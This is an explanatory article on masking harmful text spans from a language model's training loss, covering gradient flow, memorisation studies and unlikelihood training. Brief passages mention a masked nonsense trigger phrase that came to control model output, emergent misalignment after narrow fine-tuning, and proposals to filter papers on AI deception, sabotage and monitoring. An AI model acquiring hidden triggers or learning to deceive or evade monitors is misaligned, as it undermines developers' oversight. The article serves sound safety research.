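# Masking harmful spans from the training loss so that a language model reads them only as context

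## What does it mean to read text without learning to predict it?

Loss masking is a way to train a language model on text that its developers don't want it to imitate. The text stays in the model's input, but the developers switch off the training signal that would teach the model to produce the words in chosen passages. Researchers have tried this on toxic comments and on medical text that stood in for dangerous knowledge.

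### How a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. This process is called "autoregressive", meaning that each prediction depends on what came before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

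Training relies on the same predictions. Take a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and write $x_{<i}$ for everything before position $i$. The next-token loss at position $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and certainty gives zero. The training objective adds these losses over all positions, $\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \ell_i$, and an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so as to bring the sum down. Over enough text the model picks up grammar and facts this way, and also the habits of whoever wrote the text. The objective treats a slur exactly as it treats a line from a chemistry lesson.

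Developers apply this loss at several stages. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. The model starts from random parameters and trains on raw text, with a loss on every token. The resulting model does little except continue text. Lambert shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then runs on into unrelated web text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, often conversations. Lambert notes that basic fine-tuning keeps the pretraining loss but uses a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten to a hundred times lower.

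Continued pretraining lies between the two. A partly or fully pretrained model trains further on raw text, by default still with a loss on every token. Researchers who study masking often choose it because pretraining from scratch is expensive. For example, in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025), Wang, Finlayson and colleagues took a nearly finished copy of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and reran only the last 4 billion tokens of its training with toxic text mixed in.

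### Two roles for every token

Each token enters the training objective in two ways. At its own position, the model has to predict it, and Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this its target role in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. At every later position, the token is part of the input the model uses to predict other tokens, which is its context role. The loss $\ell_i$ measures only the target role of token $i$. Whatever the model learns from using that token as context shows up in the losses at later positions.

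In ordinary training, tokens always serve both as context to read and as targets to predict. Yuan and colleagues tested whether separating these roles matters by planting wrong tokens in the training text. They trained GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI design, from scratch on 9 billion tokens of web text. They replaced about a tenth of the tokens only where the model had to predict them, only where it read them, or in both places. Some replacements were random and therefore very hard to predict. A cleanly trained model had an average loss of 17.4 on them, compared with 4.0 on the original words. Others were plausible words that a second language model had proposed, with an average loss of 6.6. The researchers then measured how much worse each model predicted clean text.

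The random words did more damage as targets, while the plausible ones did more damage as context. The same reversal appeared in SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and in continued pretraining of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. The differences are modest (between 0.04 and 0.09 in average loss at a 10% replacement rate), and the experiment tested noise, not harmful text. Still, it shows that a token's own loss is a poor guide to its effect as context, so masking the loss need not remove that effect.

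### The masked objective, worked on one sentence

Loss masking acts on the target role alone. The developer gives each token a label $m_i$, equal to 1 for the tokens to mask and 0 for the rest, and trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} (1 - m_i)\,\ell_i .$$

Where $m_i = 1$, the loss term is zero, so the model's prediction of that token contributes nothing to the gradient. Retained tokens, which have $m_i = 0$, keep the ordinary next-token loss. A separate classifier normally scores the text beforehand to produce the labels.

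Suppose a developer wants to mask the insult "useless idiot" in the sentence "Sam called him a useless idiot then apologised". If, for simplicity, every word is one token, the masked span is two tokens long.

| Position | What the model reads | What it has to predict | $m_i$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start of text) | Sam | 0 | kept |
| 2 | Sam | called | 0 | kept |
| 3 | Sam called | him | 0 | kept |
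| 4 | Sam called him | a | 0 | kept |
| 5 | Sam called him a | useless | 1 | zero |
| 6 | Sam called him a useless | idiot | 1 | zero |
| 7 | Sam called him a useless idiot | then | 0 | kept |
| 8 | Sam called him a useless idiot then | apologised | 0 | kept |

Ordinary training would add up eight losses here, and masked training adds up six. Training no longer pushes the model towards writing "useless" after "Sam called him a", or "idiot" after that. But the model is still trained to predict the next words, "then" and "apologised", from a context that contains the full insult. Predicting "apologised" matters more, because people apologise after insults. A model that has recognised the two masked words as an insult will predict "apologised" more easily than one that has not, so the loss at position 8 pushes the model to recognise them. Wang and colleagues build their method on this pressure,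 and write that it forces the model to understand the masked text. That seems too strong as a general statement, because if the words after a masked span would have been just as likely without it, the model gains little by attending to it.

Other methods handle the two words' roles differently. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) defines removal as replacing each masked word with a placeholder and dropping the loss there too, so the model reads "Sam called him a ___ ___ then apologised" and neither reads nor predicts the insult. An unlikelihood loss leaves the insult in the input and adds a loss of $-\log(1 - p)$ for each of its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token, so training pushes the probability down. A tag is a special token or input signal that marks text as harmful or unreliable, and the model usually still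 reads and predicts the marked text.

Tagging can serve a different purpose from masking. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) train a model to predict hazardous answers when a special token is present and to refuse when it is absent, so the model keeps the knowledge and the token controls when it is used. Tagging and masking can also be combined. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the tag is masked, so the model reads it throughout the training text and learns to condition on it but is never trained to predict it.

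### A familiar precedent

Models were trained to read text without predicting it before this was done with harmful text. Instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests, uses pairs of a user's prompt and a good response. The conventional loss covers only the response, so the prompt is a masked span. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) defines this loss as an average over the response tokens, each predicted from the whole prompt and the response so far. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes masking both the user's instructions and the control tokens that structure a conversation when tuning Bielik, a Polish language model.

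Masking the prompt during fine-tuning is common but not universal, and it may not be the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, varying the weights on the prompt and response losses between 0 and 1. Averaged over five benchmarks, the conventional setting (no weight on the prompt, full weight on the response) was not the best in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. On individual benchmarks, the best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of 75 cases. Some of the advantage of other weightings surely comes from selection, since the researchers tried 35 weightings per combination and picked the best on the same benchmarks they used to report the results. Still, the result is a reason to expect masking to have a drawback, because predicting a token teaches a model something that reading it only as context does not always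 make up for.

Prompt masking shows that models train well with gaps in the loss, but it isn't evidence that a model stays unable to write the masked text. Developers don't mask users' questions to keep the model from learning to write questions. The model can already write them when instruction tuning starts, because it saw a great many in pretraining, with a loss on each token.

### Why developers do not simply delete the text

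Instead of masking harmful documents, developers routinely filter them out before training, which works to some extent. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, and scores on ordinary benchmarks did not drop significantly. The researchers had to choose the filter's threshold with some care, because an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

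Harmful material often sits in a few lines of an otherwise useful document, and a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the whole document or keep all of it. Short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French, although its developers had trained it on English documents, because some of those documents quoted occasional French sentences. Removing every such passage by deleting documents would also remove a great deal of English.

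A second drawback is that the model may become worse at handling harmful text. A model that moderates comments, for example, has to recognise insults. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining on toxic text made models better at recognising and handling harmful requests. Rathi and Radford cite similar findings that models which saw less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic queries. Those findings are about toxicity, and the effect may differ for a body of knowledge such as medicine.

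Keeping all the text has the opposite drawback. Ordinary next-token loss on a toxic comment trains the model to write toxic comments. Developers can try to suppress this behaviour afterwards, typically with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers steer further training. But Wang and colleagues regard such suppression as brittle, since attackers have found ways around it, and Rathi and Radford argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. Masking is meant to keep the benefit of the text as context without training the model to produce it.

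### Changing a disposition or withholding a capability

Developers who mask text want one of two rather different things, and much confusion about whether masking "works" comes from mixing them up.

The first aim is to change a disposition, meaning what the model tends to do, such as lapsing into abuse or giving reckless advice with great confidence. People with this aim don't mind the model knowing what abuse is. Wang and colleagues' study of toxic Reddit comments has this aim, and so does *TAME* (2026), which deals with emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In its experiments, masking a small share of the tokens in flawed medical advice cut the misbehaviour 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model. For the Llama model, the masked tokens were mostly expressions of unwarranted confidence, and masking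 them reduced the model's learning of the medical content much less than its learning of that tone.

The second aim is to withhold a capability, meaning what the model can do if someone tries to make it. The developer picks a forget domain, such as making biological weapons, and wants the model to be as bad at it as possible while staying good at everything else, the retain domain. Rathi and Radford pursue this aim, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A model that declines to discuss weapons but could explain them after a little persuasion would meet the first aim but not the second.

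Reading masked text as context is useful if toxic text makes the model better at spotting toxicity, but it defeats the purpose of masking if weapons text gives the model a working grasp of weapons. Rathi and Radford raise this worry about loss masking, noting that the model might form useful internal representations of the forbidden words simply by reading them. They therefore also test removal, which hides the words completely but leaves gaps in the text.

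Some material can affect both a model's capabilities and its dispositions. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers, which might leave a model "less capable of such behaviors, and less inclined to engage in them". Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could thin out stories about misaligned AI, in case models come to act them out, and could also filter technical information about the tests and monitoring used to catch a misbehaving model. The stories would mainly affect disposition, and the technical information would mainly affect capability. Neither group tested its suggestions.

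The two aims also call for different evidence. A disposition shows in normal use, so researchers can sample the model's answers to ordinary or mildly provocative prompts and count the bad ones. A capability needs a harder test, because the relevant user is someone working to extract it. Researchers need to ask the model difficult questions on the subject, then fine-tune it on relevant text to see how quickly the missing ability returns.

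## What does a masked span still change in the model?

A masked token has no loss of its own, but it still affects the losses at later positions, which training adjusts the model to reduce. Tracing that adjustment backwards through the network helps show what a masked span can still change.

### Tracing the gradient

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes it through $N$ layers. Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $h_i^{(n)}$ is its state after layer $n$. Within a layer, an attention step gives position $i$ a weighted mix of information from positions 1 to $i$, never from later ones, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score $u_v \cdot h_i^{(N)}$ for every vocabulary token $v$, where $u_v$ is that token's output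 vector, and converts the scores into probabilities for token $i+1$.

Training then runs this computation in reverse. It works out the gradient, meaning how much a small change in each number would change the loss, and the optimiser uses it to adjust the model's weights. Below the top layer, the gradient that reaches the state of token $i$ is a sum over all later retained tokens:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}}{\partial h_i^{(n)}} = \sum_{t=i+1}^{T} (1-m_t)\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_i^{(n)}}, \qquad n < N.$$

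At the top layer only one term remains, since the top-layer state feeds nothing except the prediction of the next token:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}}{\partial h_i^{(N)}} = (1-m_{i+1})\,\frac{\partial \ell_{i+1}}{\partial h_i^{(N)}}.$$

Here is what the two formulas give for "Sam called him a useless idiot then apologised", with "useless idiot" masked.

| Token read | What its output predicts | Signal at its output | Losses that train its lower-layer states |
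|---|---|---|---|
| him | a | yes | "a", "then", "apologised" |
| a | useless (masked) | none | "then", "apologised" |
| useless | idiot (masked) | none | "then", "apologised" |
| idiot | then | yes | "then", "apologised" |
| then | apologised | yes | "apologised" |

Masking "useless idiot" removes the training signal from the outputs at "a" and "useless", which predict the masked words. The output at "idiot" still gets a full signal because the next word is not masked, so the model learns directly how to continue after an insult. The exact edges of the mask matter too, because if it ended one word early, training would teach the model to complete "useless" with "idiot".

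Gradient from the loss on later words still reaches the lower-layer states of the masked words through attention. When the model predicts "apologised", the position of "then" attends to the states of "useless" and "idiot", so gradient flows back into those states and down to the embeddings of the two words. If the later positions barely attend to the insult, almost no gradient flows back. If the masked span ends the text, training on the text is the same as training on a copy that stops before the span.

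A transformer uses the same weights at every position, whether it is reading or generating text. An update that helps it recognise "useless idiot" as an insult therefore also changes the weights it uses to generate text. Masking a harmful span from the loss removes the updates that come from predicting that span, but not those that come from using it as context to predict other tokens. This fits the corruption experiments of Yuan and colleagues, in which wrong words did damage as context even where the model never had to predict them.

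How much a masked span affects training through the losses on later tokens seems to depend on the model's size. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, a 2024 paper, describes a "myopic" training scheme that blocks gradients from the loss at each position to the states at earlier positions. The experiments suggested that small models like GPT-2 do little to prepare information for later positions, and that what a position computes for its own prediction mostly happens to be useful later as well. Larger models did a non-negligible amount of preparation. Later losses are the only source of training inside a masked span, so if this pattern carries over, a large model would adapt more than a small one to text that it only reads. Masking results from small models may therefore not hold for large ones.

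### When reading and writing share a vector

Each vocabulary token has an input embedding, which represents it when the model reads it, and an output vector $u_v$, which the model uses to score it as the next token. Some models keep these separate, while others, such as GPT-2, use one vector for both. Sharing saves many parameters relative to the size of a small model. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 vocabulary tokens with 768 numbers each, so a second table would add about 39 million parameters to the model's roughly 124 million.

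If the model has separate input and output vectors for each token, an occurrence of "idiot" in a masked span gives the word's output vector no upward push. Retained positions where another token is correct still push it down slightly. At every retained position, the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is $p_v - 1$ for the correct token and $p_v$ for all the others, where $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to that token. Training therefore raises the correct token's score and lowers every other score in proportion to its probability. If a token were masked wherever it occurred, its score would only ever be pushed down, but most words in harmful passages also appear in retained text, where they get the usual upward push.

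If the model uses the same vector to read a word and to score it as a next word, training on text that follows the word can also change how likely the model is to write it. The gradient that flows back from "apologised" into the embedding of "idiot" alters the vector used to score "idiot" in every text and at every position. The score may rise or fall depending on the state the vector is multiplied with, and the masked objective does not control which. Because the change applies to single vocabulary tokens, it could make a word somewhat more or less likely in general, but it is much less suited to storing a particular sequence of words.

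### Averaging over all tokens or only the retained ones

The masked objective is a sum, but most training code divides by a number of tokens so that the size of the loss doesn't depend on the length of the text. A developer who masks has to choose that number. Let $R$ be the number of retained tokens among $T$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}(1-m_i)\,\ell_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i}(1-m_i)\,\ell_i = \frac{T}{R}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}.$$

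The two gradients point the same way but differ in length by a factor of $T/R$, which is 1.33 when a quarter of the tokens are masked. Under plain gradient descent, where each step is the gradient times the learning rate, averaging over retained tokens instead of all tokens is then the same as raising the learning rate by a third.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each update by a running estimate of how large the gradients usually are, so a constant factor in the loss mostly cancels out, but one that varies from batch to batch doesn't. Suppose one batch of 1,000 tokens has nothing masked and the next has 900 masked. If the developer averages the loss over all tokens, each retained token counts equally, and the second batch produces a much smaller step. If the developer averages over only the retained tokens, each of the 100 left in the second batch counts ten times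 as much as a token in the first. This gives extra weight to the words around harmful passages, which a developer may have mixed feelings about. In very large batches, the masked share varies less, so the difference between the two methods shrinks.

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, measured how masking affects ordinary learning. They masked a quarter of the tokens in general web text and averaged the loss over the retained ones. They compared models after 200 billion retained tokens, for which the masked models had to read 267 billion. All the models ended with nearly the same loss on held-out text. When the extra tokens were supplied through larger batches, the masked model's loss followed almost the same curve as the ordinary model's. When they were supplied through more steps, the masked model had lower loss for most of training, probably because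 its learning rate stayed high for longer. A comparison between masked and ordinary training can thus reflect a difference in learning rate or in the number of supervised tokens, and researchers need to match these before attributing a difference to masking.

### Can a model recite what it has only read?

To recite a passage, a model has to predict many tokens in a row correctly, and masking removes the training signal for every token inside the span. On the gradient account, verbatim recall should therefore be very hard.

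In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 (125 million parameters) for three passes over emails from the energy company Enron, after adding an invented signature with a name, address and phone number to 100 of the emails. They trained one model normally and masked the signature from the loss for the other. They then prompted each model with a sign-off and the name (11 tokens) and drew 100 samples. The normally trained model reproduced the whole 59-token signature every time, and the masked model never did. With only a space as the prompt, the rates were 47% and 0%.

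The result is clear but narrow. Zero out of 100 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the researchers counted only verbatim copies of the signature, so they would have missed a phone number leaked on its own. The signature also seems to have come at the end of the emails, as it does in the example they print. If so, it would have served as context for almost none of the text the model was trained to predict, and deleting it would have prevented leaks just as well.

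In their other experiment, Kosireddy and Lucas inserted a nonsense phrase, "milk represent particular", somewhere in the middle of 100 emails and added a fixed sentence announcing a watermark at the end. They masked the phrase and kept the loss on the sentence. When prompted with the phrase, the resulting model wrote the watermark sentence in 89% of samples, against 75% for a model trained without masking. With an empty prompt, the model trained without masking produced the trigger phrase in 6% of samples and the masked model in none. The pattern was the same after a single pass over the data, with watermark rates of 33% with masking and 14% without. Kosireddy and Lucas suspect that the higher rate under masking may come from their settings or the small samples. Whatever the cause of that difference, the masked model learned to react to a phrase it was never trained to write, so a masked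 span can gain control over what the model writes next.

A study of hospital letters had mixed results. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge letters. Patients' and doctors' names appeared in the input but never in the text the models had to produce. The researchers then prompted the models with the 50 tokens before a name. Llama 3.2 1B completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When the prompt also included the first letter of the name, correct completions rose from 25 to 91 after fine-tuning, but the number of different names stayed at 15. Across five training runs, the fine-tuned model averaged about 46 correct completions and 14 different names, and the number of completions varied widely. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, correct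 completions fell from 83 to 48. Szep and colleagues stress that fine-tuning made the 1B model more confident about the names, and they regard the risk as persistent. But they do not report whether the training loss included the input tokens, so the study can't show whether names leak from masked text.

### Secrets in the answer and in the masked input

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled study at OpenAI with canaries, which are invented training records that contain a known secret. They fine-tuned models on pairs of an input, which is masked from the loss, and a target, which is retained in it. In the simplest task, the input is a rough email and the target is a polished version that ends with a four-digit code. The target always contains the code, so the model is always trained to write it. Only the masked input varies, showing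 the code, an encoded form of it, or a placeholder. The study thus measures how masked text affects the learning of retained text, not whether a model can repeat something it has only read.

The masked text had a large effect. The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 64 canaries that each appeared 64 times, and then asked for the codes with the input code hidden. Every model trained with the placeholder recovered all 64 codes, while every model trained with the code in view recovered none.

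They also used a finer measure called exposure, which ranks the true code among all 10,000 possible ones:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r,$$

where $r$ is the rank of the true code. First place gives 13.29, and a code in the middle of the ranking, as chance would put it, gives 1. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify bank customers' queries, had a median exposure below 1.2 after 64 appearances with the code in view. With the placeholder, it reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

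This makes sense because a model that can copy the code from its input predicts it almost perfectly, so the loss on the code is near zero and little gradient is left to tie the code to the rest of the email. When the input contained a different code, the bank model copied the new one every time. With a placeholder in the input, the model can only lower the loss on the code by storing the code in its weights.

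A model can do this copying without understanding the masked text. In some runs the input gave each code as a binary string. After 64 appearances, two Qwen3 models recovered all 64 training codes from the matching strings, but they recovered none of 256 new codes given in binary. They had learned something like a lookup from familiar masked strings to answers, much as GPT-2 learned to answer a masked nonsense phrase with a watermark.

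When the code was visible, the model read it and was trained to predict it many times, but still couldn't recall it from the surrounding email. It is reasonable to infer that a code the model saw only in masked input would be even less firmly stored in the weights. However, Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that other prompts might extract more, and that low exposure doesn't guarantee privacy.

Their timing results are relevant to the choice of loss average. For GPT-OSS-20B with eight placeholder appearances per canary and a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 when the canaries came early in training and 13.29 when they came late. With a learning rate that decayed over the run, it was 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones. If memorisation is that sensitive to the learning rate when the model reads a canary, a masking scheme that changes the effective learning rate could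 change memorisation for that reason alone.

### The goldfish loss

Before anyone tested masking on selected private details, Hans and colleagues had used it against verbatim copying in general. Their goldfish loss leaves out about one token in $k$, regardless of content, so a model reciting a training passage keeps reaching tokens it was not trained to predict in that passage. They calculate that a model that gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 will reproduce 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. Dropping every third token from the loss lowers that chance to about 1%, even if the model can still guess each dropped token with a probability of 0.95.

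The same tokens have to be dropped each time a passage appears. If a different random set were dropped each time, the model would eventually train on every token in the passage. Hans and colleagues therefore pass the preceding tokens (13 in their main setting) through a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a seemingly random number, and drop the next token if the number falls below $1/k$. A repeated passage then has the same tokens dropped each time.

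"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" reports a deliberately extreme test in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of the articles verbatim with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss at $k=4$. In a more realistic test, 1.1-billion-parameter models were pretrained on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times. With $k$ at 3 or 4, the models' overlap with those passages was mostly indistinguishable from that of a model that had never seen them. When the $k=4$ model tried to continue the passages, it departed from the original at a dropped token in 81% of cases, which fits the gradient account because the model gets no training signal for predicting those tokens.

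The goldfish models still retained traces of the text. A membership inference attack tests whether a given passage was in the training data. One version of the attack became much weaker against these models, but a stronger version still identified well over 60% of training passages in every goldfish setting, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand.

Later work has mostly confirmed the protection against recitation, with some limits. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports tests on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with only 2% of tokens dropped from the loss. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8B model reproduced most test passages nearly perfectly, with an overlap score above 0.95 out of 1, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4 and did about as well on ordinary benchmarks. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) compares the original goldfish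 models with a rival method that changes words at generation time. Dropping more tokens reduced memorisation further but made the models worse at predicting text, and the rival method did as well without changing training. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the open language model of that name, describes a weakness that Hans and colleagues had also flagged. The hash depends on the exact preceding tokens (50 of them in Apertus), so an extra line break or a slightly different edition of a book changes which tokens are dropped, and the model can learn from one copy what was dropped in another.

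### How far this carries over to harmful text

Phone numbers are unusually easy to protect by masking, because a model can't work one out from the rest of its training data if every copy is masked. In practice, developers have to find the copies first, for instance by looking for tokens to which a model assigns low probability, and they will miss some. Masking is less effective against abuse and dangerous knowledge. The words of an insult appear throughout the unmasked text, and a model in continued pretraining can usually write insults already, just as it can write users' questions before instruction tuning starts.

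The privacy experiments also use a narrower measure of success, since a model passes if it can't produce a particular string. A model that never recites a masked toxic comment may still write a fresh one, and a model that can't recite a chapter on toxins may still be able to explain it. Hans and colleagues found that on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model that hadn't trained on the added Wikipedia passages did poorly, and adding the passages helped the goldfish models as much as the ordinary one. The result shows that a loss mask can stop recitation without stopping learning, but it isn't evidence about fully masked documents, because the goldfish models kept the loss on most of each passage.

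The findings about context probably transfer better. A masked trigger phrase came to control the text after it, and a code in the masked input changed what the models stored about the answer. Harmful spans should affect the retained words around them in the same two ways. The canary study also suggests a drawback of removing spans. A harmful detail may appear both in a passage that the filter catches and in a retained sentence that it misses. If a placeholder replaces the passage, the model has to store the detail to predict that sentence, but if the passage is masked and still visible, the model can copy the detail from it. None of these studies tested this with harmful text, and a paraphrased detail may behave more like an encoded code than a plain one.

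Finally, the attacks in the privacy work used prompts, repeated sampling and searches over likely continuations. Kosireddy and Lucas did not train their finished models any further. Doing so would have had little point for an invented phone number, since no related text could help a model rebuild it. Further training might matter more for a subject such as medicine, where related text is plentiful.

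## How does leaving a span out of the loss differ from penalising it?

Training neither encourages nor discourages a masked word, and it doesn't teach the model an alternative, so what the model later writes in similar contexts depends on what it generalises from other text. To actively suppress the word, a developer can instead penalise it with a loss that grows with the probability the model gives it. The difference matters most when the model already has a bad habit, or when a classifier has mislabelled harmless text as harmful.

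### One position with three possible next words

Suppose a model has read "Sam called him a useless" and that only three words can follow: "idiot" with probability 0.2, "man" with 0.5 and "player" with 0.3. The training text continues with "idiot", which the classifier has labelled harmful.

The gradient on a word's score shows what training does to it. A negative gradient means that the optimiser raises the score, and a positive one means that it lowers it. Under the ordinary loss the gradients are, as before, $p-1$ for the word that came next and $p$ for the others. Under masking they are all zero. For the unlikelihood loss on a harmful word $h$, the gradient on the score $s_v$ of any word $v$ is

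$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_v}\bigl[-\log(1-p_h)\bigr] = \frac{p_h}{1-p_h}\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[v=h]-p_v\bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v=h]$ is 1 for the harmful word and 0 for the others. This follows from the derivation that Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) give in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, the paper that introduced the loss. Here the fraction is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying it by 0.8, −0.5 and −0.3 gives the third row below.

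| Training signal | Gradient on "idiot" | Gradient on "man" | Gradient on "player" | Probability of "idiot" after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, "idiot" comes next | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| "idiot" comes next but is masked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Unlikelihood loss on "idiot" | 0.2 | −0.125 | −0.075 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary loss in another text, "man" comes next | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

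The last column is calculated by moving each score by exactly its gradient. A real optimiser changes the network's shared weights instead, so the scores at any one position move far less, and scores at other positions change too.

The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of "idiot" and raises the probabilities of the other two words in proportion to what they already were. It contains no information about which of those words is right, so if the second most likely word had been another insult, that insult would have gained the most probability.

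### Why masked words can still become less likely

The last row of the table describes a retained position elsewhere in the corpus where the model gives the same three probabilities and the next word is "man". The gradient on "idiot" there is 0.2, the same as under the unlikelihood loss.

Masking is therefore not entirely neutral for words that appear only in masked spans, because training on the retained text pushes their scores down and never up. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that models rarely saw in training, describes an extreme case in which models learn to give highly negative scores to tokens that are never the correct prediction. The same would happen to a slur if a developer managed to mask every occurrence, but most insults consist of ordinary words that also appear in retained text.

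Whether masking a span and penalising it lead to different results depends on what else follows the same context in the corpus. Suppose the words "you absolute" occur 100 times, followed 90 times by a masked insult and 10 times by "legend". A model that could set its probabilities for this context independently of all others would minimise the masked objective by giving "legend" a probability of 1, since the only remaining losses are on that word. Adding an unlikelihood loss on the insults wouldn't change this optimum, though training would probably reach it faster. But if all 100 continuations are masked insults, the masked objective doesn't favour any probabilities for the next word. The probability of an insult may stay where it was or change with what the model learns from similar phrases. An unlikelihood loss would still be minimised by giving the insults a probability of zero, but it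 wouldn't determine how to divide the probability among other words.

Real models share weights across contexts, so neither result holds exactly. Still, the example suggests that masking suppresses a word best when similar contexts in the retained text have harmless continuations. Online insults mostly meet this condition, since people also finish the same sentences politely. The same effect may explain why Wang and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on text about invented authors, with their names masked but not penalised, mostly wrote "she" or "he" in place of the names. If every sentence in a chapter on toxins is masked, the chapter gives the model no alternative to learn.

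### An old habit survives masking

A masked word contributes no gradient of its own, however likely the model is to produce it. If a pretrained model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.9 in some context, training on a thousand masked examples of that context does not directly lower that probability, and any change has to come from the retained text. Masking can therefore keep a model from acquiring a tendency, but it is poorly suited to removing one. This is one reason Wang and colleagues started with OLMo 1B, whose developers had already filtered toxic text out of its training data.

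Removing a habit later is harder than preventing it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that large language models resist forgetting their training data, and that larger models resist more. In its experiments, the best method, which tagged each sentence as good or bad, worked better when used throughout a pretraining run of 3.3 billion tokens than when started halfway. The scores were 0.0013 and 0.0018 on a measure of how much personal information the models wrote, where lower is better. The experiment used tags in a model of 124 million parameters, but there is little reason to expect masking to do better as a late correction, since leaving a span out of the loss does not train the model against writing it.

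### From repetitive text to toxic text

Unlikelihood training was developed to make language models' output less dull and repetitive. Models tend to repeat themselves under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. For example, GPT-2 wrote "Portuguese" again and again when continuing a passage about a song in several languages. Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and found that 44% of the four-word sequences in its greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

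To reduce repetition, they penalised, at each position, the words that had already appeared in the passage, while still training on the word that came next. This cut repeats to 28%. They then fine-tuned the model for 1,500 updates, half of them on average with a penalty on repeated sequences in the model's own output, which cut repeats to 6%. Perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

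In that first step, the model always has a correct word to move towards. If "idiot" is the unwanted word and "man" the real next word, the ordinary and unlikelihood gradients add up to 0.4 on "idiot", −0.625 on "man" and 0.225 on "player". In harmful text, the unwanted word is itself the real next word, so the model learns what to avoid but not what to write instead. Success against repetition is therefore weak evidence that the penalty would work on harmful text.

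Korbak and colleagues used the unlikelihood loss in pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch, with the ordinary loss on acceptable sentences and the unlikelihood loss on the rest. They did this separately for toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Unlikelihood cut toxicity substantially but barely reduced the other two. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, the unlikelihood model was by far the most robust of all the models on toxicity, but the least robust on personal information, where it did no better than ordinary training.

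The penalty also hurt the models' performance. The model trained against toxicity scored very low on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the model trained on code solved fewer programming problems than models trained with any other method.

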